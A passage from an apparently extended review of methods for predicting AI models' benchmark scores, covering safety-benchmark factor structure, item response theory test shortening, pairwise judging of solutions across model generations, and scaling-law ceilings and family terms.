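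This can prevent a forecaster from deriving a single prediction from a seed score. Suppose that test A suits tendencies from −3 to 1 and test B suits those from −1 to 3. With the paper's settings for ranges of this width, a model that scores 54% on A could have a tendency of either −3 or 1. The prediction for B is 4% if the tendency is −3 and 100% if it is 1. The forecaster needs another test to tell which tendency the model has.

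Instructions can also shift a model's tendencies. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues told twelve models to show traits such as caution and sociability at seven different levels. For most combinations of model and trait, the correlation between the instructed level and the measured tendency was at least 0.9. To predict a tendency, a forecaster therefore has to know what instructions the evaluators will give.

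Adding tendencies helped only slightly with predicting ordinary benchmark results. On benchmarks left out of the fit, a method that used both abilities and tendencies predicted better than one that used abilities alone for 10 of 12 models. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the combined method correctly identified which was which about two more times in 100. On benchmarks included in the fit, it brought no significant gain. The tendencies were mild, such as risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge, so the size of the gain may not carry over to scheming.

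### Ten questions from the same test

In the August 2026 analysis of eight safety benchmarks by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one factor explained 47% of the differences between models, two explained 69%, and all three (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm) explained 77%. These figures come from the 134 of 192 models with complete results. The researchers are confident only that there are at least two factors.

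On three benchmarks, estimates of the full score from about ten chosen questions had errors 18 to 34% smaller than estimates from ten random questions. With 50 questions, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that some tests could be shortened even further. On one benchmark, six of the 5,694 questions ranked models almost as the full test did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. For the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, 78 of 1,273 questions gave a correlation of 0.90. But on SafetyBench, a general safety quiz, even 3,000 questions chosen by the paper's method didn't reach 0.90, while about 556 random ones did.

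Achieving these results is much easier than predicting a model's score on a test it never took. If an evaluator draws ten questions at random from a benchmark and the model gets half of them right, the best estimate of its full score is 50%, with a standard error of about 16 points. This estimate doesn't depend on earlier models, because the model has answered part of the test. Results from earlier models help the evaluator choose better questions, but for a withheld test the evaluator has to use those results to infer the whole relation between one test and another.

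The choice of questions can also become outdated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues selected questions using a random three quarters of the models and checked them on the rest, so they did not test the questions on a later generation of models. They warn that the questions may not stay informative for future models. Spagliardi and colleagues likewise caution that a question's estimated difficulty depends on the set of models tested as well as on the question itself.

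The correlations between the eight benchmarks show how much harder it is to predict one test from a different one. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and their correlation of 0.89 would reduce the typical error by 54% compared with guessing the average. AdvBench and a health benchmark belong to the same factor, but their correlation of 0.58 would reduce the error by only 19%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both correlate strongly and negatively with a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, so a forecaster who assumed that a safe model does well on every safety test would predict in the wrong direction. Refusal strictness and truthfulness have a correlation of 0.01, so knowing one exactly would barely help to predict the other.

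## Old models as the reference for new ones: two tests across generations

Most of the back-tests described so far check a method once. Two studies from 2026 repeat the same forecast as new generations of models arrive, always with older models as the reference cohort. Their results show when a relation fitted on older models still predicts newer models' results and when it fails to.

### Clues in correct answers

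Models that all score near the top of a saturated test may still differ in how they reach their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, AISI and several other institutions, tests whether a model's correct solutions to easy questions can predict its ability on hard ones.

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release, usually eight to a group, and used each group as the reference cohort for the next. They used science, mathematics, coding and cyber tests. A question counted as easy if the three strongest models in the cohort had all answered it correctly. For each subject and half-year, the researchers gave the prediction methods only correct solutions, to at most 100 easy questions, so the target's score on those questions could not inform the prediction. The methods had to predict the target's ability on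 the remaining, harder questions. The researchers estimated that ability with item response theory.

The best method was pairwise judging. A language model from the old cohort reads two correct solutions to the same question and picks the one it thinks came from the more capable model. If it prefers the target to an older model in w of n comparisons, the target's estimated ability is

θ = θ₀ + ln((w + 1) / (n − w + 1)) / k

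Here θ₀ is the older model's ability, and k measures how strongly the judge's choices follow differences in ability. The researchers estimate k by having the judge compare the older models with one another, much as ANCHOR calibrates its judges. Suppose k is 1.5 and the judge prefers the target in 30 of 40 comparisons with a model whose ability is 0.5. The target's estimated ability is then 0.5 + 1.04 / 1.5, or about 1.2. The method averages these estimates over all the older models and tests, and pulls the result towards the cohort's mean when the evidence is weak.

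For the 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for guessing the cohort's mean. Pairwise judging was typically off by about 0.5 units and guessing the mean by about 1.2, while the late-2025 models ranged over 2 units in coding. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cyber but not in science or mathematics. Other methods had much larger mean squared errors: 0.86 for a regression on simple features of the text, such as its length and the number of hedging words, and 1.01 for asking the judge to rate one solution at a time from 1 to 10.

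### A baseline without progress

Guessing the cohort's mean is a weak baseline because it assumes that models don't improve in six months. A forecaster could instead assume that the next cohort will improve by as much as the last one did. We can use the study's capability estimates for each model to work out roughly how well that assumption would have done in early 2026.

| Subject | Error removed by repeating the last gain | Error removed by pairwise judging |
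|---|---|---|
| Coding | 87% | 93% |
| Cyber | 85% | 88% |
| Science | 74% | 44% |
| Mathematics | None (error more than doubles) | None (error rises by 39%) |

Both columns compare the squared error with that from guessing the cohort's mean. They aren't exactly comparable, because the estimates behind the first column use all the questions and the study's own errors use only the hard ones. But it seems that anyone who knows new models are usually better could get much of the judges' advantage in coding and cyber. The trend failed in mathematics because the large gain between early and late 2025 didn't repeat. The trend also gives every model in a group the same prediction, so a forecaster can't use it to judge whether a particular target is stronger than its contemporaries.

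The results also depend on how an easy question is defined. Weaker models failed some questions that the three strongest older models had solved, so the solutions to different questions came from different sets of models. When the researchers kept only questions that every model in both groups had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% of the baseline's to 49%. In science, it exceeded the baseline's. Coding did best, at 19%, perhaps because two models can solve a long programming task in very different ways.

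### The arrival of reasoning models

On one physics question in the study, the older model GPT-OSS-20B gave a short answer from memory, while the newer and stronger GLM-5.2 wrote a derivation about three times as long. The judge preferred GLM-5.2 whichever solution came first, and praised the derivation as rigorous but missed a mistake in it. The judge picked the stronger model, but because of a feature that only happened to go with ability among the models it had seen.

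This approach failed in mathematics in early 2025. The late-2024 cohort had no reasoning models, but five of the eight new models were reasoning models. Pairwise judging underestimated all five by 2.1 to 3.0 units, with a mean squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 on the other three new models.

Guessing the cohort's mean would have been more accurate. That guess had an error of 3.41 over all eight models, so its error on the five reasoning models was at most about 5.5. All five were stronger than the average older model, so the judge must have led the method to place at least one of them below that average.

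The long reasoning text may have made the judge less accurate, since it was a Llama model from 2024 that didn't reason this way. But when the researchers removed the reasoning from the solutions, the error fell only to 3.37, and that improvement could have been due to chance. The regression on text features did far worse, with an error of 578 in mathematics. The new solutions probably differed so much from the old ones in length and style that the regression extrapolated far beyond the data it was fitted to.

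By late 2025 the cohort included reasoning models, and the judge was also a reasoning model. The error in mathematics fell to 0.27, compared with 2.23 for guessing the mean. A forecaster who added the first reasoning models to the cohort would therefore have done well on the next ones, which fits the BenchPress finding that recent models are the best basis for predicting new ones. This helps little with forecasting the first model of a new kind.

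A large jump in ability doesn't seem to be enough to cause such a failure. Among the later targets, the error of pairwise judging didn't grow with their lead over the strongest model in the cohort, even though some were 0.8 to 0.9 units ahead. Two of the reasoning models that the judge misplaced in early 2025, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, were also only about 0.8 units ahead of the best older model in mathematics, but the relation between a model's solutions and its ability had changed.

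Reasoning models do not explain every failure. The test covered five half-years in both science and mathematics, and in four of the ten cases pairwise judging did no better than the mean. Only one of the four was mathematics in early 2025. In two others, the error matched the mean's to two decimal places, probably because the judge's choices were so uninformative that the method fell back on the mean. The fourth was mathematics in early 2026, when both groups already had reasoning models. In coding and cyber, judging beat the mean in every period, but there were only two periods to test.

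Predictions also get worse quickly as the cohort gets older. For science scores in early 2026, the error was 0.25 with a cohort from six months earlier, 0.47 with one from a year earlier and 10.39 with models from 2023. The error grew with distance in the same way when the researchers predicted older models from newer ones. This is more evidence that the difference between the models matters more than whether the target is stronger.

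### What stayed fixed

The study estimated each question's difficulty once, from all the models, including those released after the simulated forecasts, and used that estimate for every generation. This puts the generations on one scale, but it assumes that questions that were relatively hard for models in 2024 were also relatively hard for reasoning models. If reasoning made long algebra problems much easier and left factual questions as hard as before, a single ability score would hide the difference. The study therefore tests whether the link between written solutions and ability holds across generations. It doesn't test whether the link between two benchmarks holds, which the ECI and BenchPress rely on.

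The researchers also tried six closed models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Developers of such models usually hide the reasoning, so the judge saw none for any model. Pairwise judging beat the cohort's mean on all six. That is encouraging, but the test covered only coding, where the method works best. The mean also came from open-weight models of late 2025, so nearly any method that recognised the closed models as stronger would have beaten it.

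On the main set of models, removing the reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.20 to 0.75 in cyber.

The most useful result for estimating a withheld cyber score may be that coding solutions predicted cyber ability with an error of 0.33, compared with 1.39 for simply predicting the mean. Science and mathematics solutions gave errors of about 1, not significantly better than the mean. An outsider with access to a released model could run ordinary coding tests and have a judge compare the solutions with those of older models. Judging a whole group of models in one subject cost the researchers $55 to $105. The outsider would still need the older models' cyber results to calibrate the judge.

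### Observational scaling laws

The second study builds on scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's performance improves with its size, training data or computing power. The usual version predicts the model's error at guessing the next word:

L = E + A / s^α + B / t^β

where s is the number of parameters, t is the amount of training text and the other letters are constants to fit. As either s or t grows, its term shrinks towards zero and the error falls towards E. Developers use such formulas to plan training runs, but an outsider wants to know the score on a particular test, which next-word error predicts less reliably.

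In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and two colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, the older method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared with BenchPress. The method uses the published results of many existing models instead of specially trained ones. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that the method predicts a new score from capability values obtained through principal component analysis. The PC-1 measure that Pimpale and colleagues tested also comes from this kind of analysis.

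### A ceiling for each amount of training

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, build on this work but estimate a ceiling instead of an average. For a given amount of training compute, the ceiling is the score that only 2% of models exceed. Developers and hobbyists make many versions of the same base model by training it further, and these versions vary widely in performance. The ceiling describes how good the best of them usually get.

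The curve is an S-shape in the logarithm of compute:

q = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here q is the ceiling, z is the base-10 logarithm of the compute used to train the base model, and y₀, L, a and b are constants to fit, with b at least zero so that the ceiling never falls as compute increases. To make the curve follow the top of the data, the fitting procedure weights a score's distance above the curve 49 times as heavily as the same distance below it.

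Zhang and colleagues avoid using the single best score because one strange model can determine it. A version of the small model Llama-3.2-1B, released as "Benchmaxx", scored 48% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, while the next best version scored 8%. Nobody has shown how it did so, but a ceiling drawn through it would overstate what such a small model can normally do. The best score also tends to rise simply because more people try.

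The main data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran the same six tests in the same way on thousands of open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the ceiling to the models from one period and checked it against those from the next. On four tests, covering logic puzzles, graduate-level science, multi-step stories and academic knowledge, the share of new models above the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. In the earliest comparison, too many new models exceeded the ceiling on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on a test of following instructions.

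This standard is less demanding than it sounds. If 4% of new models exceed the ceiling, twice as many as intended, the error is 2 points. A useless ceiling of 100% on every test would also have an error of 2 points, because no model would exceed it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a measure that penalizes a ceiling for being too high, which was stable on the same four tests. Averaged over all six tests, the S-curve's error on that measure was about 21% lower than the error of a flat ceiling, which ignores compute.

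The researchers then tested about 2,400 more open-weight models released up to March 2026, many of them built on base models that the leaderboard had never included. The old ceilings stayed above the best new scores on most tests. The clearest exceptions were on MATH Level 5, where several models exceeded the old ceiling, most of them with high training compute and new base models.

A separate fit by model size suggests that the ceiling on MATH Level 5 for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Training such a model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations, at the usual six operations per parameter per token. The curve fitted to all the leaderboard periods together gives a ceiling of only 54% at that amount of compute. On MMLU-Pro, the academic knowledge test, the corresponding figures are close, at 52% by size and 56% by compute.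 A forecaster in 2026 could therefore have used an old ceiling for academic knowledge, but an old ceiling for mathematics would have been far too low.

Compute predicted mathematics scores no better among leading closed models. Among those for which Zhang and colleagues had compute estimates, scores on the science test GPQA rose with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock competition did not.

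A ceiling can still be useful when a score is missing, because someone trying to rule out a dangerous ability needs an upper limit more than a best guess. But none of the six tests measures a dangerous ability, and the leading developers no longer publish their training compute.

### Three kinds of cohort shift

The failures in mathematics have something in common that the successes lack. Separating three ways in which a new model can differ from its cohort helps show what it is. Suppose every earlier model scored 30 points lower on a cyber test than on a mathematics test. If a new model scores 80% in mathematics, its predicted cyber score is 50%.

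If the new model differs from its predecessors only in having more of the same general ability, the prediction should be about right. The relation may bend at high scores, but not because of anything particular to the new model.

The new model may instead have a different mix of abilities. If its developer trained it heavily on mathematics and raised its mathematics score from 65% to 80% without changing its hacking ability, its true cyber score is 35%, and the prediction is 15 points too high. Training that favours hacking would make the prediction too low.

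Finally, the testing conditions may differ. If the evaluators give the new model ten times as many tokens on the cyber test as they gave the old ones, it may score 65% even though its abilities fit the old pattern. Testing a different version of the model, as METR did with the early Claude Mythos Preview, has a similar effect.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests both of the changes in the models themselves. Pairwise judging still worked when models gained more of the same ability, but it failed when reasoning models became much better at mathematics and wrote solutions in a new style. Because the gain and the new style arrived together, the study can't fully separate the effect of a new ability profile from that of a new way of writing.

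Zhang and colleagues checked their ceilings in later leaderboard periods only within the range of compute that the old and new models shared. Their test is therefore weak evidence about models trained with much more compute than any in the cohort. It does show that when training methods improved at the same compute, mathematics scores diverged from scores on the other tests. Their component analysis suggests why this divergence can't be predicted from compute. Three components accounted for about 95% of the differences in scores, but only the largest rose clearly with compute. The other two, which describe a model's relative strengths, barely changed with compute.

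Neither study really tests a change in conditions. The leaderboard used the same procedure for every model, and Zhang and colleagues followed it for the newer ones. In the transcript study, the closed models' reasoning was hidden, which changed what the judge could read but not how the models took the test. This is a serious gap for dangerous-capability evaluations, where token budgets, safeguards and software often change between releases. An evaluator could fill it by rerunning a few old models under the new conditions and measuring how much their scores change.

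### Detecting a shift

When some new models have taken both tests, a forecaster can check directly whether the relation between the tests has changed. Zhang and colleagues did this with two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME competition. They suspected that models released after the competition might have seen its problems in training. They fitted

logit(AIME) = α + β × logit(MATH-500) + γ × new

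where "new" is 1 for models released after the competition and 0 for earlier ones. If γ is above zero, new models do better on AIME than old models with the same MATH-500 score. With 90 models, the estimate was above zero but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). A modest shift could easily go unnoticed in a sample of that size, and a developer's private test may have results for only five or ten models.

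An evaluator building a cohort for a new test may not need to run every old model. Zhang and colleagues devised a way to choose models that are spread over the range of compute and together give the most information about the curve. About 20% of the full testing budget was enough to recover nearly the same ceilings, as was 5% on two of the tests. In the transcript study, removing the strongest models from the cohort did much more damage than removing the weakest, so an evaluator with a small budget should include the strong ones.

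### A term for each model family

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, try to account for differences in profile within the statistical model. A family is a set of models that share a design and training method, such as the Llama 3 models of various sizes. The ability of a model in a family is

θ = α + β₁ ln(s) + β₂ ln(t) + β₃ ln(s) ln(t)

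where s is its size, t is its amount of training data, and α is a term that all members of the family share. A family with a high α gets more ability from the same resources. Each model has four abilities of this kind, which the researchers identify with mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. Each benchmark depends on its own mixture of the four, through an S-curve that starts at the score a model would get by guessing.

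They fitted this to 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. The mathematics ability depended more on the amount of training data, and common sense more on model size. For about 6 × 10²² training operations, the fit predicts that a model with 0.7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would have the best mathematics ability, while one with 71 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens would have the best common sense. Both results lie at the limits the researchers set on training data, so they aren't practical advice, but they show how two models trained with the same compute could have very different ability profiles.

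The family term α also gives a range for the expected score of an untested model. In an invented example with one ability, size and data contribute 0.5, and results from smaller models in the same family put α between 0.3 and 0.9. The total is between 0.8 and 1.4, which the S-curve converts to an expected score of 69 to 80%. For a family with no known results, a forecaster can only assume that α resembles the values for other families. If those values follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the expected score ranges from 19 to 92%, which reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to be of much use.

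Cai and colleagues tested only the easier case, predicting larger models from families whose smaller members were already in the data. They hid about ten models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B, and nearly all the known scores fell within the method's 95% intervals. The test doesn't show whether the method can predict a model from a new family. Most intervals were narrow, but those for graduate-level science and multi-step stories were much wider, mainly because scores on these tests vary a lot even among models with similar abilities.

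A new training method can also turn a familiar model into a new family. Cai and colleagues treated the chat version of a model as a separate family from the original because they found the effects of the added training hard to predict. For the Yi-1.5 models, this training clearly improved instruction following and changed the other abilities little. An outsider rarely knows whether a developer's next release has the same α as the last one. The method also assumes that extra size and data help every family equally, an assumption the researchers would like to relax.

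### Separating size from ability

Kearns sees a more basic problem with observational scaling laws. Larger models do better on nearly every test, so the largest component in a table of scores may mostly measure size. If so, it would look like general ability but be of little use for comparing two models of the same size with different training. Component analysis also models all the variation in the scores, including noise and labelling errors, so it may count one benchmark's errors as part of a model's ability.

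Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities" model in which a language model's size helps predict its abilities, and those abilities predict its benchmark scores, with room for measurement error on each benchmark. If a few mislabelled answers inflate a model's score on one benchmark, this approach can attribute part of the score to error instead of raising the estimate of the model's ability. Kearns reports that, on results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, this approach fitted the data better than ordinary factor models, which ignore size, and predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

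That improvement is in predicting results on new tests, and it is weaker evidence about new generations of models. It would help an outsider predict results on a withheld test unlike any public one, provided that some models have results on it. The mathematics failure of early 2025 would be a good test of both remedies. A researcher could fit them on models from 2024 and check whether their intervals contain the scores of the first reasoning models.
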